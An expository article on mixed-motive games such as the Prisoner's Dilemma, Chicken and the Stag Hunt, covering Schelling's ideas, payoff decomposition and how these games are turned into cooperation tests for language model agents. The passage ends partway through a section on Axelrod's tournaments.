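# Mixed-motive games and their use in evaluating language model agents

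## Games in which interests partly align and partly conflict

A mixed-motive game models a situation in which the parties share some interests and conflict over others. A buyer and a seller both want a deal, but the seller wants a higher price than the buyer does. Fishing crews that share the same grounds all lose if the stock collapses, but each crew earns more this season by catching more fish. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents such situations by listing what each party can do and how each fares under every combination of choices.

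Researchers now put language model agents into these games. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate new text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and the means to act on it, such as an email account or a budget. These agents deal with people, firms and one another on somebody's behalf. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, argued that AI systems used throughout the economy need to be good at cooperating.

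### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game consists of players, the actions each player can choose, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only get them token sentences for possessing firearms.

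To cooperate, in game theory, is to take the action that helps the group at a cost or risk to oneself, so here it means staying silent (the robbers cooperate with each other, not with the prosecutor). To defect is to take the self-protecting or exploiting action, which here means confessing. With simple numbers in place of prison terms, the game looks like this, with A's payoff first in each cell:

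| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A player's best response is the action that earns them the most given what the others do, so defecting is A's best response in both cases. Cooperating is a dominated action, one that earns less than some other action whatever the others do. B has the same payoffs, so if both players look after only their own payoff, they both defect and get 1 each.

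That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If A switched to cooperating while B kept defecting, A's payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. In 1951, the mathematician John Nash suggested equilibrium as a general solution for games, as Myerson (2009) notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. The social optimum, the outcome with the highest total payoff, is mutual cooperation. Its total is 4, compared with 3 when one player defects and 2 when both do. A social dilemma is a game in which individual incentives lead players away from an outcome they would all prefer.

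Game theorists usually write the four payoffs as letters: R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, T for the temptation to be the lone defector and S for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. That order alone gives each player a reason to defect, and players need to know only their own payoffs to see it. But the order doesn't determine which outcome has the highest total payoff. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the players now get more in total when one exploits the other than when both cooperate, 5 rather than 4. To rule this out, some writers add the condition that R is at least the average of T and S.

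The payoffs also have to include everything a player cares about, which need not be selfish. If each player in the table above values the other's points as much as their own, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3, and against a defector, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2. Cooperation now dominates, so the game is no longer a dilemma. An observer therefore can't tell from cooperation alone whether a player has misread the incentives or cares about something the written payoffs leave out.

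Doubts about the equilibrium date back to the game's origin. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times, and the pair did not defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher seem to have regarded the dilemma as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Nash replied that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single round.

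### Between pure conflict and pure common interest

The term "mixed-motive game" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. When he published *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), game theory had made most of its progress on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Schelling placed these at one end of a spectrum, and at the other end he placed games of pure common interest, in which the players rank all outcomes in the same order. His standard examples were chess for conflict and charades for common interest.

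Schelling illustrated the range from pure conflict to pure coordination with one story. Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win whenever they get off at the same station, it is pure coordination. In the third version, both are again rewarded for meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at the other, so their interests partly align and partly conflict.

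Schelling distinguished pure conflict, pure common interest and mixed-motive games by plotting every outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. The points all lie on a downward-sloping line in pure conflict and on an upward-sloping line in pure common interest. In a mixed-motive game, the line between at least one pair of points slopes up, and the line between at least one other pair slopes down. The Prisoner's Dilemma is mixed-motive because both players gain in moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2), while one gains what the other loses in moving from (0, 3) to (3, 0).

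Players with a common interest are partners and players in pure conflict are opponents, but Schelling could find no good word for the relation between the two sides in a strike, a negotiation or a limited war. He settled on "bargaining game" or "mixed-motive game", and explained that "mixed" describes the relation between the players, not any confusion in a player about what they want. Twenty years later he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister. Strachey had always known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side, but he had thought they were separable until Schelling's book showed him that they could be parts of a single structure.

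Most games lie in the middle or toward the common-interest end. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two actions each, counting only how each player ranks the four outcomes, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* finds some common interest in the overwhelming majority. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by teaming up against the third. Machine learning researchers had nevertheless spent much of their effort on chess, Go and poker. By the paper's rough count, 10 to 15 per cent of machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent research were to research on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers.

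### Chicken, Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes

Three other two-player games come up as often as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each has a different obstacle to cooperation.

In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. Swerving is the cooperative action. Suppose both get 3 if both swerve, a driver who goes straight against one who swerves gets 4 and leaves the other with 2, and a crash gives both 0. The payoff order is T > R > S > P, so mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. Neither action is dominated, because the best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight, and the best response to one who goes straight is to swerve. The game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, each with one driver swerving, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. Every outcome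 except a crash adds up to 6, so the drivers' only common interest is to avoid crashing. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) lists the same game under the names Snowdrift and Hawk-Dove.

The Stag Hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, both get 4 if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. The payoffs are ordered R > T ≥ P > S. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first, but hunting stag requires trust in the partner. If a hunter thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability q, hunting stag yields 4q on average, which beats a certain 3 only when q is above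 three-quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, should hunt hare.

Some theorists prefer the Stag Hunt to the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of cooperation. They argue that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, so the problem of reaching it has no solution, whereas in the Stag Hunt reaching it is hard but possible. In *NetworkGames* (2025), language model agents with assigned personality types played a Stag Hunt in which each player earned 5 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter earned 3 and the stag hunter 0. The agents cooperated in only 53 per cent of decisions on average, although hunting stag earns more on average than hunting hare against any partner who cooperates more than a third of the time.

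*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sorts the three cooperate-or-defect games by two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R. Fear is the loss that a player avoids by not being the sucker, P − S. A positive number means that the motive is present:

| Game | Payoff order | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
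| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | One swerves, one goes straight |
| Stag Hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 0 = 3 | Both hunt stag, or both hunt hare |

Battle of the Sexes does not fit this scheme, because neither action is the cooperative one. In the original story, a man and a woman want to spend the evening together but cannot communicate. He prefers a prize fight and she prefers the ballet. Each ranks being together at their own favourite event first (a payoff of 3 here), being together at the other's favourite second (2), and being apart last (0). The game has two equilibria, one at each event, and again the players disagree about which is better. The third version of the Holmes and Moriarty story is also this game.

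Writers disagree about whether the Stag Hunt is a mixed-motive game. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) treats the hunters as having no conflict of interest, because they want the same outcome and only have to coordinate on it without talking. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* counts the game as a social dilemma with mixed incentives, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) likewise treats fear without greed as enough for a social dilemma. By Schelling's test, the game is mixed, since each hunter would rather be the one with the hare than the one hunting stag alone, and the line between the payoff points (0, 3) and (3, 0) slopes down. The disagreement is over whether to consider only the best outcome or all of them, and a hunter who doubts the partner has good reason to consider them all.

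### Bargaining, threats and focal points

Chicken and Battle of the Sexes each have two pure-strategy equilibria, and a bargain over a price has a range of them. Any price in the range is better for both sides than no deal, and each side knows that the other would give way rather than lose the deal. Schelling wrote that "there is no resting place" in such a bargain. Because payoffs alone do not determine the outcome, he studied what bargainers do to settle it.

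Players can gain an advantage by giving up some of their own freedom. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse to pay any more. A seller who sees the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all has to accept. But if the seller makes a binding commitment to $19,000 first, or at the same moment, there is no sale. In Chicken, the equivalent is a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. If the other driver notices, she has to yield.

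Schelling was interested in threats to do something that would hurt both sides, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Once such a threat has failed, its maker has no reason to carry it out, and the other side knows this beforehand. The threat therefore works only if its maker is bound to it, perhaps because a reputation is at stake. Dividing a threat into smaller ones can also help. A donor country that threatens to end all aid over a misuse of funds is hard to believe, but one that cuts aid a little for each small misuse can show early on that it is serious. Promises also need to be binding. Schelling observed that a company's "right" to be sued allows it to borrow.

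When the players can't talk, they need some other way to settle on the same outcome. Schelling gave puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. When asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked where they would meet a stranger in New York City with no prior arrangement, more than half picked Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon as the time. Many of them lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose residents might well think of the station first. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that stands out, so that each player expects the other to expect it.

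Focal points also helped players coordinate when their interests conflicted. In one puzzle, a version of the Battle of the Sexes, A got $3 and B got $2 if both said heads, the sums were reversed if both said tails, and neither got anything if their answers differed. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, even though B's would have earned more from tails if both had chosen it. In another puzzle, two people could share $100 if their written claims totaled no more than $100, and 36 of 40 people claimed exactly $50.

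Schelling then described the problem differently. Two people had to cover a $25 tax between them, again without talking, and they learned that one earned $100 a year and the other $150. The logic is the same as in dividing a sum of money, and they could still have split the tax evenly, but most now chose shares of $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added further details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to an even split. The samples are tiny by modern standards, but the results show that people who face the same strategic problem can behave differently because of details that are formally irrelevant to it, and any test built on games has to deal with this.

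### Mixed motives and mixed strategies

The word "mixed" has a second meaning in game theory. Mixed motives concern how the players' payoffs relate to each other, while a mixed strategy is a player's random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* defines a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over pure strategies, which involve no randomising.

Mixed motives and mixed strategies can each occur without the other. When Holmes is fleeing Moriarty, their interests are entirely opposed, but Holmes should randomise because Moriarty can catch anyone whose choice he can predict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, motives are mixed, but a player has no reason to use a mixed strategy. With the payoffs in the first table, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by exactly one point whatever the other does, so cooperating half the time lowers it by half a point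 on average.

Chicken has mixed motives and also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, beside the two in which one driver swerves and the other does not. Let p be the probability that the other driver swerves. With the payoffs given earlier:

- swerving earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average;
- going straight earns 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p on average.

If the other driver swerves with probability p, a driver expects 2 + p from swerving and 4p from going straight. A driver who expected more from one option would always choose it, so randomising makes sense only if the two are equal, which gives p = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so in this equilibrium each driver swerves with probability 2/3. They crash when both go straight, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Each driver's expected payoff is 2 + 2/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67. Both would get 3 if both always swerved, but that is not an equilibrium,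 because either could then get 4 by going straight.

The probabilities depend on the size of the payoffs, not just their order. If the crash is worth −10 instead of 0, the same calculation gives each driver a 12/13 probability of swerving. When both drivers play this equilibrium, the probability of a crash falls to 1/169 and each driver's expected payoff rises to about 2.92, even though a crash is now worse.

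The drivers do badly because they randomise separately. They could instead follow a single coin that both can see: heads means A goes straight and B swerves, and tails means the reverse. The driver told to swerve gets 2 and would get 0 by disobeying, while the other gets 4 and would get 3 by disobeying. Neither gains by departing from the rule, so they never crash, and each has an expected payoff of 3. A traffic light does much the same for cars at a crossing. Separate randomising does even more harm in Schelling's version of Battle of the Sexes. In the mixed equilibrium, the players fail to coordinate 13 times in 25 and expect $1.20 each, slightly less than the $1.25 they would expect if each tossed a fair coin.

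A mixed equilibrium is also hard to recognise from aggregate behaviour. If drivers in a large population meet at random and swerve in two-thirds of all decisions, each driver may be swerving with probability 2/3, or two-thirds of them may always swerve while the rest never do. The cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player cooperates, is the same in both populations, so distinguishing them requires a record of each driver's choices over several games.

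## How a social situation is turned into a game

Ana and Ben share a flat with a small kitchen that gets dirty every day. Both want it clean, but each would rather the other cleaned it, so their interests partly align and partly conflict. To model this as a game, a modeller has to decide who the players are, what each can do, what each outcome is worth to each of them, who knows what, and whether they will meet again. Very few of these decisions follow from the situation itself. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same list to sort research on language model agents: players, strategies, payoffs and information.

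### From a kitchen to a payoff table

The players are the people whose choices affect the outcome, in this case Ana and Ben. Their landlord would also like a clean kitchen but does nothing to affect it, so the modeller can leave him out unless he might come to inspect.

Each player then needs a list of actions, which here are cleaning the kitchen and leaving it dirty. Ana could also wash only her own plates, put up a rota or pay a cleaner, but a two-action game leaves out these compromises. The problem is greater for agents that interact in ordinary language because, as Hao and colleagues point out, their possible actions include any text they could write.

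Suppose the payoff from an evening with the dirty kitchen is 1 point for each of them. Each person who cleans adds 2 points to both payoffs but loses 3 points for the effort.

- If both clean, each gets 1 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 2.
- If only Ana cleans, she gets 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 and Ben gets 1 + 2 = 3.
- If neither cleans, each gets 1.

These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first table above. They depend heavily on how many points are subtracted for the effort of cleaning, which nobody can measure exactly. If it were less than 2 points, each person would clean for their own benefit and there would be no dilemma. Between 2 and 4 points, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 4, the effort of cleaning outweighs the combined benefit to both people, and both prefer a dirty kitchen to one they have both cleaned. Game theorists call this game Deadlock.

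What the players know can matter as much as what they want. Suppose the job is to clean behind the oven, which takes two people to move. An evening off is worth 3 points, doing the job together is worth 4 to each, and struggling with the oven alone is worth 0. This is a Stag Hunt. If they choose without seeing what the other does, Ana has to trust Ben to help. If Ben can see whether Ana has started before he chooses, she can safely start, because he gets 4 points for joining her and only 3 for taking the evening off. If Ana doesn't know how much Ben minds the dirt, the modeller also has to specify what she believes about that.

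Finally, Ana and Ben will face the same choice about the kitchen tomorrow. Ana can make her choice each evening depend on what Ben did the evening before, for example by cleaning only if he cleaned, so her strategy is a plan for many evenings. The table for one evening describes the base game, which is the game before the modeller adds a rule such as repetition.

### The shared part and the conflict part

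A little arithmetic splits any two-player game into a game of pure common interest and a game of pure conflict. Write A for Ana's payoff in some outcome and B for Ben's. In the shared part, both get the average, (A + B)/2. In the conflict part, Ana gets (A − B)/2 and Ben gets the same amount with the opposite sign. Adding the two parts gives back A and B. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, base a theory of bargaining on this split, and *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) contains a proof that each game has only one. For the kitchen as a Prisoner's Dilemma, it comes out like this:

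| Outcome | Payoffs (Ana, Ben) | Shared part (each) | Conflict part (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only Ana cleans | 0, 3 | 1.5 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| Only Ben cleans | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Neither cleans | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

If Ana cleans, she adds half a point to the shared part and loses one and a half points in the conflict part, whatever Ben does. Her net loss is the one point that a cooperator gives up in this game.

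The shared part is different in the oven job, where it is 4 if both help, 1.5 if only one does and 3 if neither does. The conflict part is the same as in the table. This bears on the dispute over whether the Stag Hunt has mixed motives, because the Stag Hunt here contains as much conflict as the Prisoner's Dilemma and differs only in having a larger common interest.

Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two parties should agree on if they can sign contracts and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The shared part is highest, at $340 each, when the first vendor has the beach alone. The conflict part, if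 both play it as well as they can, is worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100 to the second. Adding these gives $440 and $240, so the first vendor should take the beach and pay the second $160 to go to the airport. Kalai and Kalai (2011) acknowledge in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that the method works only for two players, because the value it assigns to the conflict part exists only for two.

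The split also requires both players' payoffs to be on a common scale. Doubling all of Ben's numbers would not change his choices, but the shared part would then be 3 whenever Ana cleaned and 1.5 whenever she didn't, as if Ben's cleaning made no difference to their common interest. The vendors' payoffs can be compared in dollars, but Ana's and Ben's feelings about dirty plates have no common unit.

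### The catalogue of two-by-two games

A modeller who can't justify exact payoffs may still be able to justify a ranking of the outcomes. In 1966, Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer classified all games with two players and two actions each by how the players rank the four outcomes, allowing no ties. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) explains the count. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 games. Many of these differ only in the order in which the actions are listed, and treating those as the same game leaves 144. Twelve of the 144 are symmetric, meaning that they stay the same when the players change places. The other 132 form 66 pairs, and the two games in each pair differ only in which player has which role. Rapoport and Guyer counted each pair once, so they had 66 + 12 = 78 games. David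 Robinson and David Goforth later counted both games in each pair and arranged all 144 in a 12-by-12 grid.

In 21 of the 78 games, both players rank the same outcome first, according to *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015). Rapoport and Guyer divided the games further, into ten categories. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) explains their method, which begins by finding a "natural outcome". A player who has a dominant action takes it, and the other player responds as well as possible. If neither player has a dominant action, and there is exactly one outcome for which no other outcome is better for both players, they choose that outcome. Otherwise, each player picks the action whose worst result is least bad. The category depends mainly on whether the players are satisfied with the natural outcome, and on whether a dissatisfied player could get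 the other to switch.

Suppose that Ana minds the dirt twice as much as Ben does, so that each round of cleaning is worth 4 points to her and still 2 to him. Ana now does better by cleaning, whatever Ben does, while he still does better by not cleaning. The natural outcome is that Ana cleans alone and gets 2, while Ben gets 3, his best possible payoff. But Ana can threaten to stop. Ben would rather help than have nobody clean, since he would get 2 points if they both cleaned and 1 if neither did. If she did stop, he still wouldn't clean, because cleaning alone would give him 0. Rapoport and Guyer called such games threat-vulnerable. They put the Prisoner's Dilemma in its own category because neither player can improve on its natural outcome by moving or threatening to move, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

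*TMGBench* (2024), which tests language models on all 144 games without ties, points out that most research has looked at a few symmetric games. The full list still excludes games with ties, such as the oven job, where Ana gets 3 points for an evening off whether or not Ben starts without her. Including ties raises the count from 78 games to 726, when games that differ only by swapping the players are counted once.

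### Greed, fear and larger groups

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, take up a definition of social dilemmas that needs more than a ranking. In terms of the payoffs R, P, T and S, a symmetric two-player game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
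2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to being the lone cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation is better than an equal chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator.
4. T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

Three facts about the cleaning produce three different dilemmas. In the middle row of this table, a clean kitchen is worth 4 points and a dirty one 0. A person who cleans alone loses 3 points for the effort, and two people who clean together lose 1 point each.

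| The cleaning | R | T | S | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's work helps a little | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| One person can do it all, but two are quicker | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Chicken |
| It takes two | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 3 | Stag Hunt |

In the first kitchen, Ana has both motives, greed and fear, for leaving the work to Ben. In the second she has only greed, because she would rather clean than live with the mess if Ben won't clean. In the third she has only fear, because she wants to help if he does. When the players' payoffs differ, *Fairness over Equality* requires the conditions to hold for each player. The kitchen in which Ana minds the dirt twice as much doesn't meet this requirement because she has neither motive, although Ben still free-rides on her work.

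Payoff tables become unwieldy in larger groups. Five flatmates with two actions each have 32 possible outcomes. Schelling found a simpler way to picture such choices. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with a *Newsweek* report on why ice hockey players would not choose individually to start wearing helmets, even after one of them suffered a serious head injury. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Each player here is affected by how many others make the same choice, not by which ones do.

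A Schelling diagram therefore plots two curves, one for each action, against the number of other people who cooperate. If each of the five flatmates can add 2 points for everybody at a cost of 3, the curves have these heights:

| Others who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cleaning | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Payoff for leaving it | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The gap between the two curves represents fear at the left end and greed at the right end. Leaving the kitchen dirty always gives a player 1 point more than cleaning it, so nobody cleans and each player gets 1 point, although each would get 8 if all five cleaned. In a five-player Stag Hunt, the curve for defecting would start above the curve for cooperating and end below it, so each player would cooperate if enough others did. In a game like Chicken, the curve for defecting would start below and end above, so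 some players would cooperate and the rest would free-ride.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) turned the diagram into formal conditions for any number of players. Everyone must prefer full cooperation to full defection and to cooperating alone, and there must be greed, fear or both. However, the paper's formula for greed and fear can wrongly indicate them, because it compares the average payoffs of defectors and cooperators within the same group, R<sub>d</sub>(i) > R<sub>c</sub>(i), where i is the number of cooperators. If the effort of cleaning took only 1 point off a flatmate's payoff, every flatmate would gain overall by cleaning, whatever the others did. But anyone who didn't clean would still be a point ahead of those who did, so the formula would indicate both greed and fear. The diagram doesn't have this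 problem because it compares one person's two options while the others' choices stay fixed. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for shared-resource games between language model agents.

### Behaviour that unfolds over time

Keeping a kitchen clean takes many actions over time. In one week, Ana might wash up on four evenings, skip two and leave a pan to soak on the seventh. Leibo and colleagues argued that in such cases "cooperate" and "defect" apply to a policy, a rule that selects an action based on what the player can currently observe. They used a Markov game, in which the players' actions earn rewards and also change the state they face next.

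To test whether a Markov game is a dilemma, the modeller chooses a measure of behaviour and two cut-offs. For example, a flatmate who washes up on at least five evenings a week might count as a cooperator and one who does so at most once as a defector, while anyone in between is left unclassified. The modeller then has each combination of cooperators and defectors play the game, and averages their long-run payoffs to get R, S, T and P. If these payoffs meet the four conditions for at least one starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

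Leibo and colleagues tried this on two simple video games with agents that learned by trial and error. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while. Agents trained with plentiful apples or short removals seldom fired and served as the cooperators, while those trained with scarce apples and long removals served as the defectors. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are near when one catches it. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced all three types, depending on the settings.

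The agents learned differently in the two games even when the payoff tables were of the same type. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to defection being harder to learn in Gathering, where it requires aiming at a rival rather than just picking apples, and cooperation being harder to learn in Wolfpack, where it requires hunting together rather than alone. A payoff table doesn't include how hard it is to cooperate or defect, so it can't predict this difference.

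Hughes and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for games with five learning agents. One of the games, Cleanup, is similar to the shared kitchen. Apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, and anyone can pick them. The researchers made some agents defect by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. The diagrams showed a social dilemma, but the researchers had partly imposed the policies being compared.

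### Whose payoffs are they?

All of this assumes that the modeller has the right payoffs. Suppose an experimenter gives Ana and Ben points according to the first payoff table for the kitchen, and Ana cleans. She may have made a mistake, or she may care about Ben.

In *Interpersonal Relations* (1978), the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out interdependence theory, which distinguishes the payoffs a situation offers people from the payoffs they act on. They called the first the given matrix and the second the effective matrix. People transform one into the other according to their concern for each other, for fairness or for the future. Someone who cooperates in an experiment may therefore be responding to different payoffs from the ones the experimenter wrote down.

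The resulting game depends on the kind of concern players have for each other. Hao and colleagues represent mixed motives by giving weight w to a player's own payoff and 1 − w to a payoff the team shares. If the team payoff is the players' average, this keeps the whole shared part of the game and multiplies the conflict part by w. In the kitchen example, cleaning adds 0.5 to the shared part of Ana's payoff and subtracts 1.5w from the conflict part, so she should clean whatever Ben does if w is below one-third.

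Concern about inequality has a different effect. Hughes and colleagues use a formula from behavioural economics that lowers a player's payoff for every point they are behind the other player (envy) and for every point they are ahead (guilt). If Ana loses half a point for each point she is ahead, leaving the work to Ben is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to her, less than the 2 she gets if both clean. If Ben doesn't clean, she still prefers not to, and envy strengthens that preference. For two people like this, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each will clean only if they trust the other to do so.

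Game theorists usually reply with the rule already introduced for the Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoffs must include everything a player cares about. On this view, the effective matrix is the game, and the given matrix described it badly. The reply is consistent, but it creates a problem for experimenters, who control the points but not how players feel about them. Without independent evidence about what Ana wants, no choice she makes can count against the theory.

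The experimenter can get some of that evidence by changing the stakes. If Ana puts equal weight on her own points and on the average, she should clean when the game deducts less than about 2.7 points for the effort and stop when it deducts more. If she cleans when the deduction is 3 points but not when it is 2.5, no fixed weight explains both choices. This method requires many decisions instead of one, and it tests both whether she cares about the average and whether a fixed weight describes that concern.

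### One risk, several games

Choosing a game is even harder when the situation is described in only a few lines of a catalogue. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test for language models from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published descriptions of AI risks with 1,612 usable entries. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to decide which entries involved strategic interaction between several parties and which of six games could represent each of those. The six games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes, a Coordination game in which any match is equally good, and a No Conflict game in which one action is best for everybody.

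GPT-5.1 classed 604 of the entries (37.5 per cent) as strategic and matched each of them with 3.01 games on average. Part of this overlap comes from the instruction to "be generous about game fit". The model matched 501 of the 604 risks with the Prisoner's Dilemma and 485 with the Stag Hunt, so it must have matched at least 382, nearly two-thirds, with both. These two games call for different remedies, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt but not in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma.

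A small change in preferences can turn one game into another. In one scenario, two rival states must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Cobben and colleagues present this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state would most like to go ahead while the other holds back. If each preferred mutual limits to a lead of its own, it would be a Stag Hunt. If an arms race were worse for each than falling behind, it would be Chicken. The topic of autonomous weapons doesn't determine which game applies, but the choice of game affects test results. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 47 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and 77 per cent of Chicken scenarios.

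For each of the 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game, GPT-5.1 then wrote a story from each side's point of view and supplied the payoffs. The same model graded the scenarios from 0 to 10 for realism and for how clearly they fitted the intended game. Cobben and colleagues kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 on both. The original matching already favoured the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the filter increased its share by passing 98 per cent of those scenarios but only 65 per cent of the Stag Hunts.

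A separate program confirmed that the payoffs had the right order in all but five scenarios. However, the right order does not guarantee a social dilemma. In 39 per cent of the Chicken scenarios, the total payoff is at least as high when one side gives way as when both do, which violates the third of Leibo and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma.

In a small human check, two members of the research team each read 30 scenarios, five for each game, without seeing the payoffs, and named the game that each scenario described. They gave the same answer for 26, which is strong agreement after allowing for chance. But this measures the readers' agreement with each other, on scenarios that GPT-5.1 had written to fit a particular game and then approved for fitting it. The check did not test whether two people would choose the same game for the original catalogue entry.

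## How a game is turned into a test for a language model agent

To turn a payoff table into a test, researchers have to describe the game to the agent, choose its partners, read its moves and convert the record of play into a score. They had met most of the difficulties in these steps with simpler programs, decades before they put language models into games.

### From Axelrod's tournaments to language models

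Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and Axelrod ranked the programs by average payoff. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament and 63 the second. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, won both.

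Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to run and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, and an entry by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third won about 31 per cent. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so he could easily have announced a different winner. The field of entrants also happened to suit tit-for-tat, and several lesser-known programs did well when Knight and colleagues added more varied opponents.

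Because of a bug, the program that had come second did not reset a counter between matches, so one opponent's behaviour could affect how it treated the next. With the bug corrected, the program came twelfth, though nobody knows whether the bug affected the original ranking. A language model test has the same problem if text from one game is still in the prompt when the next begins.

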